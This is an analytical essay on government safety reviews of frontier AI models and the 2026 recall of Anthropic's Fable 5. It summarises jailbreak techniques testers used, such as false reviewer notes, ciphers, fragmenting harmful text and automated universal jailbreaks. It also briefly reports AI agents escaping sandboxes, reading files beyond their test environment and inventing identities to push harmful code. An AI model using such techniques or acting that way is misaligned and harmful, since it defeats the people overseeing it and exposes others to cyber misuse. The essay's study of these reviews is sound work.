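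OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the full system was substantially stronger by the end. Developing a universal attack by then took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. The work spanned two releases, ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI does not date the individual fixes. The testers worked with account bans switched off and could see tools that no customer sees, so outsiders would have struggled to reach some of the flaws they found.

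Work on one danger leaves others unaddressed. SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release and obtained instructions for building explosives. UK AISI had been testing the biological safeguards, so these claims about explosives don't contradict its view of them.

Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* on 12 September 2025, the same day OpenAI published its account. CAISI and UK AISI had both tested Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect and block jailbreaks, for models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's account gives five examples of what the testers found.

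| What the testers did | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| Added false notes, such as a claim that a human had reviewed the material | Patched the weakness |
| Built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards |
| Disguised requests with ciphers and swapped characters | Improved detection |
| Split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless | Improved the filters |
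| Built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards |

The restructuring is the most impressive response in the table. Anthropic says it redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness behind the jailbreak, so the fix should last longer than a patch for one attack.

Anthropic says that testers found flaws both before and after deployment, but it doesn't say which institute found each one or in which period. Both institutes tested several successive versions before release, so they had the chance to attack later versions of the filters. Anthropic gives no retest result for any particular fix.

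### Jailbreaks in every round on GPT-5.6

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after the company responded. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the general release on 9 July, states that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They didn't appear to make the model less capable, which jailbreaks sometimes do.

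By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. It made a stronger claim about four private testing organisations, saying it had mitigated all of their findings before launch. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI may have fixed many individual jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but at launch experts could still break its cyber safeguards with a universal jailbreak, so whether the fixes held depends on what counts as a flaw. The previous model, GPT-5.5, had the same weakness. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. Each round on GPT-5.6 may still have made the next jailbreak harder to find, but OpenAI doesn't publish the times for each round that would show whether it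 did.

The company gives better figures for a jailbreak that its own automated search found. It tried this jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of tasks involving real software vulnerabilities. The model completed 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the early safeguards on, and none after further changes. Readers can judge this fix because the same attack was tested before and after, though a slightly altered attack might still get through. Comparable figures for UK AISI's jailbreaks would be far more useful than the word "mitigate".

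It is hard to say how much UK AISI added here. The private organisations were also looking for universal jailbreaks, and they had more than a month of access, starting on 3 June. OpenAI does not say how many of UK AISI's jailbreaks those organisations had also found.

### A jailbreak of Fable 5's final safeguards

Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms on 9 June 2026. It gave vetted partners Mythos 5 without blocks on cyber work, and released Fable 5 to the public with filters that send risky cyber requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give an attacker abilities that Anthropic had meant to reserve for defenders.

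Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models includes UK AISI's own account of testing the final launch version of the cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but not to complete long tasks reliably. UK AISI called these interim results from a compressed testing window, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

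Anthropic responded with a plan to keep improving the safeguards, but reported no fix for this jailbreak. The review found the flaw before release, but had no recorded effect on the released model. Testing the final version is the best way to learn how the released model will behave, but it leaves almost no time to make changes. There is a fair case for releasing the model anyway, since the jailbreak was incomplete. The institute also warned against judging the safeguards' strength by how quickly it worked.

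The finding does suggest that UK AISI could do something most other testers could not. Anthropic was paying outsiders to break very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours, and produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. This comparison somewhat overstates the institute's advantage, because the outsiders had to get the model through a whole task, lacked the access to automate their attacks, and couldn't go back a step after a block. Trajectory Labs, a private tester, also got some answers to single questions after about five days with one technique.

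Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes later updates to the safeguards, made after export controls had taken the model off the market. Those controls put so much pressure on the company that outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from UK AISI's findings.

### Why CAISI gets no credit in the 2026 system cards

Transformer is largely right that these two system cards credit several vulnerabilities to UK AISI and none to CAISI. The safeguard testing sections of both cards name UK AISI and several private companies, but not CAISI. But Anthropic credits UK AISI with a single jailbreak, which its testers then extended, rather than with several separate flaws.

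Anthropic also had an unnamed outside partner test the final Fable 5 safeguards. Transformer's point would hold even if that partner was CAISI, because the partner reported no successful attack. Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

CAISI may still have found problems. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline in mid-June. That would put the test so close to the 9 June release that the results could easily have come too late for the system card. The administration's June ban on publishing CAISI's assessments may also help explain CAISI's absence from the safeguard sections. But both companies publicly credited CAISI in September 2025, so the absence is a change.

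### Mythos Preview and time for defenders

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, is the main test of whether learning about a model early gives defenders useful time. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave access to partners doing defensive work through Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that protect critical software. It says it did this because of a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own.

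UK AISI's results support describing Mythos Preview as a leap. The model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10, and in June it was still the only model to have completed Cooling Tower. Digital Watch noted that no model had done so when the institute reported on GPT-5.5. The institute's estimate of Mythos Preview's ability therefore seems to have risen after its first tests, perhaps because of a larger testing budget or a later version. The institute judged that the model could attack small company networks with weak security once it had been given access. The simulations had no human defenders, so a well-run network would be harder to attack.

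It is unclear how much the review contributed to Anthropic's decision. The company attributes the restriction to the model's abilities, which it had also tested itself, and doesn't credit UK AISI. The institute's results may have mattered more to everyone else. A company gets a good deal of publicity by calling its model too dangerous to sell, so an outside test gives partners and officials a better reason to believe the claim.

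The head start lasted about three months on one measure. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and its strongest version completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, about the same as Mythos Preview. UK AISI had broken OpenAI's safeguards on it in every round. A company that holds back a model can delay attackers only until a rival releases a similar one. If, for example, a software maker needs 30 days to write a patch and its customers take 60 days to install it, three months is just long enough to fix a flaw found on the first day, but too short for one found in the second month.

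In Anthropic's earlier work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 found crashes in Firefox 147, and Mozilla patched the underlying vulnerabilities in version 148. Anthropic later used the old version to test newer models, with some of the browser's protections removed. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 70.8% of trials, and Opus 4.8, a less capable model, in 8.8%. Mozilla had fixed vulnerabilities that a stronger model could exploit far more reliably than a weaker one, although people who hadn't updated their browsers were still exposed. No government review was involved, so this supports giving defenders early access to models but doesn't show that reviews help.

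A bug remains dangerous until users install the patch, so the number of bugs found would be a poor measure of what the Glasswing partners achieved with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's separate programme for open-source software uncovered hundreds of bugs in its first week but produced only 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects, according to CyberMaterial. People have to check each finding and repair the code, which may limit defenders more than finding the bugs does.

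### Preparing for scrutiny and warning officials

A company might take more care simply because it expects a review. The factories in Gujarat polluted less once their auditors reported honestly, but there the regulator could punish them. For AI, the evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic gave government testers its safeguard designs, known weaknesses and internal reports, and says their questions showed where its arguments needed more evidence. Having to hand over such documents probably makes a company check them first.

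OpenAI has also put much more effort into attacking its own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that tests its web browser for the kind of hijacking CAISI had used five months earlier. In OpenAI's tests of known attacks hidden in connected apps, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 for resistance and the strongest GPT-5.6 model scored 1.000. CAISI's example may have contributed to this, but so may customers, competitors and fear of public embarrassment.

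If reviews make companies prepare better, later reviews will find fewer flaws and look less useful. A drop in findings could mean that the reviews are working, that the testers are falling behind, or that the company has learned to pass the test without making its models more secure.

The effect on officials is easier to see, because OpenAI showed the US government its plans and GPT-5.6's abilities before launch. At officials' request, OpenAI began with a limited release on 26 June, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), and the general release followed 13 days later. Whether those 13 days made anyone safer depends on what the partners did in that time.

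### Who reports the successes

Most public information about these fixes comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts in September 2025. NIST's short statement that followed, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), credits CAISI's research and evaluations with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. CyberScoop relied on OpenAI's account for the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Both the reviewer and the company benefit from a success story, because it shows that the review was useful and the company acted responsibly.

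The companies seem unlikely to have made up their accounts, because UK AISI or CAISI could contradict them, at least privately. They also published some unflattering results in 2026, including jailbreaks that UK AISI found within hours. Omission is a bigger worry, because a company has little reason to describe a finding that it disputed or chose not to fix. Readers therefore can't tell how many such findings there were.

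A company may report a finding without naming who made it. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sealed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic disclosed this and rated it low in severity but did not identify the partner, so readers can't tell whether it was a government reviewer. Outsiders can also check how clearly a company reports its findings. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google, but it did not test the models, so it couldn't confirm that a fix worked.

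### No comparison with unreviewed models

No study compares models that governments reviewed with similar models that they did not. Mythos 5.1 seems to offer a chance for such a comparison, since Anthropic released it without giving it to UK AISI. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that, on one of Anthropic's own assessments, the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic evidently could improve a model without a British pre-release test.

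But Anthropic had already learned from British testing. In the incident that led UK AISI to tighten its security, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and all but two of these involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented identities to win a maintainer's approval for adding harmful code to a real open-source project. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. The company then tightened its own containment and monitoring. An unreviewed model may therefore benefit from its predecessor's review, which makes it very difficult to compare reviewed and unreviewed models cleanly. The incident also counts against the reviews, because the testing itself created a risk.

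A randomised trial would avoid some of these problems but would need far too many models. Suppose testers later find a serious jailbreak in 60% of unreviewed models and 50% of reviewed ones. Researchers would need about 385 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If developers released 20 frontier models a year, the trial would take about 38 years.

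### Fixed flaws and fewer attacks

Even a fix that works may not prevent an attack. An attacker blocked by one model can try another company's, or download a model that has no monitoring. The attack might also have failed without the fix because the attacker lacked something else, such as laboratory skill or access to the target's network.

A partial fix can still do some good. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attack would quickly become impractical if each exchange needed a new jailbreak. That is a sensible reason to worry less about narrow jailbreaks, but UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were the most dangerous kind by OpenAI's reasoning, because they were universal and some worked throughout long tasks.

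Direct evidence on attacks would have to come from records such as banned accounts and investigations of real intrusions. It would be most informative for common crimes like fraud or ransomware, where a change in the rate might be detectable. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would provide almost no evidence about whether a safeguard had helped.

### What a useful record would contain

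A standard record for each finding would answer most of these questions about fixes. The reviewer could keep the record confidential at first, then publish it once the danger had passed, leaving out details that would let someone carry out the attack.

| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Who found the flaw, when, and in which version | Whether the reviewer found it, and whether that was before release |
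| Severity, on a scale that all developers use | Whether a large number of findings means many serious ones |
| Whether the company or another tester already knew of it | The marginal effect |
| What the company changed, and the date | Whether the fix reached the public version |
| Result of a retest with the same attack and with new variations | Whether the fix stopped one attack or a whole class |
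| Misuse of the flaw after release, if any | Whether the fix mattered outside the test |

A shared severity scale may be coming. Anthropic has published an early draft of one for jailbreaks, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. Someone with no product to sell would need to check a scale written by developers, since a company could make its record look better by rating its own flaws as minor.

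To measure what others already knew, the company could deposit a sealed list of known flaws before the review starts. Suppose the list has 20 serious flaws and the reviewer finds 10, of which 5 are on the list. Half of the reviewer's findings are then new. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many serious flaws exist, by the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake:

20 × 10 / 5 = 40

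On that estimate, the reviewer found a quarter of the flaws. The method assumes that the two teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher and the reviewer's share lower.

Keeping the list of known vulnerabilities sealed would take time from the deeper search. Anthropic gives government testers its known vulnerabilities so that they don't waste time rediscovering them, which helps when a test lasts only a few weeks. A compromise would be to keep the list sealed for the first week, to get a clean measurement, and then open it so that testers could spend the rest of the review on the deeper search.

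## What happens when a review goes badly

If a company wants to release a model despite a serious finding, officials can respond in three ways. They can advise the company, which is free to ignore them. They can use a formal power to order the company to delay, limit or withdraw the model, with a legal penalty if it refuses. Or they can apply informal pressure by asking the company to wait when both sides know the government could hurt it in some other way.

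A government that pressures a company to delay a release can be as effective as one that orders the delay, but a court usually has nothing to examine if the government only made a request.

### Who can stop a release

CAISI and UK AISI can only advise. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, while UK AISI's findings at least inform the work of British regulators. The June 2026 executive order adds no power to block a release.

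In June 2026, officials used a formal power that belongs to another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. BIS can require a company to get a licence before it sends controlled technology abroad or gives it to a foreigner inside the United States.

| Body | Advice | Formal power over a release | Informal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
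| CAISI | Yes, mostly in private | None | Little of its own |
| UK AISI | Yes, partly in public | None | Through ministers and other agencies |
| NSA, under the June 2026 order | Yes, including whether a model is covered | None | Possible, through the rest of the government |
| BIS | Not its main job | Can require a licence for foreign access | Yes, by threatening to require one |

The American body that specializes in testing models has no power to stop a release, and the body with that power relies on others for testing. When something goes wrong, it matters whether the two work together.

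### From release to recall in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the partners-only Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the report reached the government.

By Friday officials were calling Anthropic, and the two sides disagree about almost everything in those calls. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who thought the company had not taken the problem seriously. The official claimed Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and told Fox that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that officials gave no details in the first call, only asking the company to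 take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Both accounts could be partly right. A company given 90 minutes to withdraw a product will probably ask for evidence first, and an official in a hurry may take that as a refusal.

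Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that, "until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg noted that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

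Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The same evening, it objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company argued that applying that standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the directive the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

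### How serious the jailbreak was

The main factual dispute is whether Amazon's technique gave ordinary users the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5's partners. Gold writes in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government thought it did. Sacks went further and described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

According to Anthropic, the technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The company then gave the same problems to other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration.

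This comparison addresses the right question, which is how much an attacker gains over the tools already available. If Anthropic's results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it tested the examples in Amazon's report. The same technique might have worked on harder problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve, and a fairer test would try it on those.

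Ma (2026) reported in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* that one outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, supported Anthropic. She read Amazon's report and concluded that the findings were "not a jailbreak", only the kind of prompting that defenders need. Anthropic had shown her the report, so she was not chosen at random. However, Fox reported that five other companies testing the release had also found a workaround that unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument, mainly because it named the models it compared, and anyone with access to them and to Amazon's report could repeat the test.

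### What CAISI had tested

A pre-release review is supposed to find problems like this, so it matters what CAISI had done before 9 June. Anthropic said on 12 June that "the US government" had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, alongside UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff. It did not name CAISI, which is the most likely candidate given its testing agreement with the company, but another agency could have done the work.

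On 30 June Anthropic said that CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and their replacement, but did not say when the first test took place. CAISI apparently ran a test days before the shutdown, but Fable 5 was shut down after only three days on sale, so the test could have come just before or just after the release. Some part of the US government very probably tested the safeguards before release, and CAISI tested them at some point, but the public accounts do not show what CAISI itself tested before 9 June or what it found.

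Accounts of CAISI's influence also conflict. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department did that work and pointed to CAISI. Transformer reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model and that his office's tests seem to have had little effect. It attributed the decision to a struggle among people the president listens to, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

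These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Kessler said where the department's testers work, but did not quite say that they had recommended the controls. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers consider both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If they already thought so on 12 June, their assessment is very unlikely to have been the reason for the recall. But this is Anthropic's report of CAISI's opinion, and strong safeguards can still have one bad gap. Transformer's account seems more likely, but a dated CAISI report could show otherwise.

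### The terms of the return

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Axios reported that it was unclear how the company had dealt with the government's concerns.

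For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Soon after the model returned, some users complained that it had become more restrictive about basic biology, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

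The new classifier is the clearest product change to come out of the episode. CAISI tested it before Fable 5 went back on sale, so this was a kind of pre-release review. It had unusual leverage, since Commerce could have kept the model off the market if the test had gone badly. Whether the classifier made anyone much safer depends on the earlier dispute over whether older models could already do what the technique unlocked. If they could, the fix mostly closed a gap of little use to attackers, while somewhat inconveniencing programmers.

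Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". According to DW's summary of his letter, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. The letter, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw for Reuters, allows the department to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

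Those terms give Anthropic an incentive to underreport. It must report malicious activity to the same department that can take its model off the market, and no published rule sets how serious the activity must be before the department does so. Anthropic may still report everything, but it would have less to lose by doing so if it knew in advance which reports would lead to a recall.

Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, technical staff to work alongside them, and a "significant compute allocation". CAISI has little money, so free computing power could make its tests much better. But CAISI would then depend on a company it reviews for something it can't easily buy.

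### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case began before Anthropic's had ended. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this cooperation started before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain why OpenAI cooperated.

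The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" at first. Lutnick also called Altman, even though OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

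The limited release went ahead on 26 June with around 20 partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch but had not expected limits this tight. In public, OpenAI described the partners only as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government". The memo suggests that officials did something closer to approving each partner, which is a much stronger intervention than receiving a list.

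OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from one unnamed source, that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, which followed the next day. Altman then described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). If the changes made during those talks included stronger safeguards, the delay may have improved security somewhat, but Altman also had reason to speak well of officials who had just cleared his company's model.

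No officials are known to have issued a legal order here, and they didn't need to, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler made the same connection, replying that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's route. The review is voluntary only in a limited sense, since a company that declines it risks those restrictions.

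### Real costs and no criteria

These two cases suggest that government review doesn't only benefit the companies reviewed. Anthropic lost its newest public model for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 13 days for a full launch. Both companies made changes while they waited. Other companies noticed too. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that an adviser to several large developers told Politico the industry seemed to be "walking on eggshells", afraid that even asking for clarity might bring on export controls.

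The costs of the recall do not prove that the review was rigorous. Anthropic recalled Fable 5 after its release, following a report from another company, and the government had published no criteria that the model could have failed. Officials told Fox that Fable 5 was the first test case for the executive order, but the agencies did not finish the order's framework until August. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approach "almost vibes-based".

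Amazon may not have had a bad motive. It is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies the company's computing power, so it stood to lose from the recall, though it also sells its own AI models. A reviewer should welcome a good tip from anyone, but outsiders can't tell what the government did to check Amazon's.

Comparing the two cases makes the lack of criteria more worrying. Commerce withdrew Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. A few weeks later, officials cleared GPT-5.6, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks the institute reported, and officials may have had classified evidence about either model, which could explain the difference. But if the government applied one standard to both, it is hard to tell from the public record what that standard was.

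A setback for a company shows that a review was substantive only if dangerous models are more likely to suffer it than safe ones. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and officials restrict 60% of the dangerous models. If they also restrict 40% of the safe ones, because of political quarrels or unchecked tips, a restricted model has only about a 14% chance of being dangerous. If they restrict 5% of the safe ones, the chance is about 57%. A restriction delays a company by the same number of days in either case, but only in the second do companies have a strong reason to build a safer model.

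Some of the harm fell on defenders, because Mythos 5's partners lost access to it for two weeks or more over a flaw in a different product's safeguards. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Ma's article that developers might also keep more models to themselves and become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. That would seriously weaken voluntary reviews, which depend on those conversations.

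Neither case fits the idea of an endorsement very well, because the government said no at first in both. Lutnick's announcement comes close to one, though. His department withdrew a product and later "approved" it without saying what standard it had failed or then met, and the announcement gave Anthropic a cabinet secretary's public approval.

### Whether the law allows it

The legal case for the recall rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. They cover intangible technology as well as goods, and treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

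Rozenshtein, a law professor writing before the letter became public, called this framework "facially plausible". He thought a model's weights were the best fit, since they are the technology itself. Some of a model's answers might also count, because the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as cyberattack tools. He was much less sure that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

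Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case against treating access to Fable 5 as an export. Users send the model text and get text back, but never receive its weights or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. But the regulations exempt compiled software from the rule on foreigners inside the country, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not make access an export.

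According to the essay, the rule Lutnick cited in the letter also does not match the restriction he imposed. The rule covers military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries that includes Russia and China, but he restricted foreigners of every nationality and did not identify any such use.

The case against seems stronger for ordinary users, but a court may not rule for a long time. Legion LegalTech, which used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented it.

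Even if the recall was lawful, export control is a poor tool for delaying a dangerous release. It restricts foreigners, and it stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that checked its customers' passports could have kept selling the model to any American, including criminals.

Congress could pass a law requiring government approval before a model is released. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that such a requirement would probably survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment if it came with procedural safeguards. They also think agencies would need a new statute to impose it, because courts expect Congress to authorise such important decisions clearly. Their main worry is that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

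The speech question is less settled than that conclusion might suggest. In the 1990s the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence to share his encryption software. A federal district court accepted that his code was speech, but the litigation ended without a binding precedent. A developer fighting an order to delay a model would probably make a similar argument.

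### Brussels and Beijing

The European Union chose to enforce after release. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, but does not have to wait for permission to release the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

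This avoids delaying harmless models and lets the developer go to court. But a dangerous model may already be in use when the Commission acts, and if the developer has published the weights, a recall can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, do require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. A 2024 technical standard sets some numerical tests, such as that a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought not to answer. Companies therefore know part of the threshold in advance, unlike Anthropic in June. But a clear procedure can still enforce a bad standard. Many of those questions concern political content, and Loesel's warning about licences that grow to cover a model's opinions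 applies here most directly.

### The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Six days after the recall, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick, asking mostly for information that a proper process would have made public (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the controls and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first.

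One of the four, Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July with Republican Nathaniel Moran. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) connects the bill to an OpenAI agent that had broken out of its test environment and hacked a technology company. The worry in the Fable 5 case was different, because it concerned what a person might do with the model.

The Center for American Progress described that bill and the Frontier Act, another recent proposal, as early attempts to deal with some of the problems the recall exposed. The center wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Both bills face the same January deadline as those that would strengthen CAISI. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security",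 so the officials who would have to apply a future bill may resist it.

### What a fair power to delay would need

Anyone judging a review should first check whether officials set a threshold before they saw the model. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, but Commerce evidently disagreed. With an agreed scale, the two sides could at least have argued about the score. Parts of a threshold may have to stay secret so that attackers can't learn from them, but the developer should know whether its model crosses the threshold, and why.

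One named official should make the decision, because a company can't easily get a mistake corrected if it doesn't know who made it. Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic, but according to Transformer, at least half a dozen people were trying to influence the outcome. In OpenAI's case, two White House offices made the request, and a cabinet secretary then phoned about it.

Officials should give written reasons that state the evidence, the harm they expect and the change that would satisfy them. They can put secret details in a classified annex. Requiring reasons also protects careful reviewers, because a politician who overrules their findings has to explain why.

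Urgent cases make a deadline harder to design. If a jailbreak really gave users the abilities of a cyber weapon, waiting a month for a full assessment would be reckless. Officials could issue a short emergency order that lapses after, say, ten days unless they back it with evidence. An order that lasts "until further notice" puts pressure only on the company to finish the review. The American AI Security Act would put some of that pressure on the NSA, because its reviews would lose their force if they ran late.

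An appeal is useful only if it is decided quickly. Legion's lawsuit was a week old when the government lifted the controls, and an ordinary case can take years. A panel of judges or technical experts with security clearances could hear a dispute within days, but it would need the power to lift the order, not just criticise it. The developer should also be able to appeal against a request if officials have made clear what will happen to a company that refuses.

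## What is published and what a passed review lets a company claim

After officials cleared GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 for general release, both developers could tell customers that the US government had examined their model. No US agency is known to have published test results for either model. Critics have this situation in mind when they say reviews give companies reputational cover.

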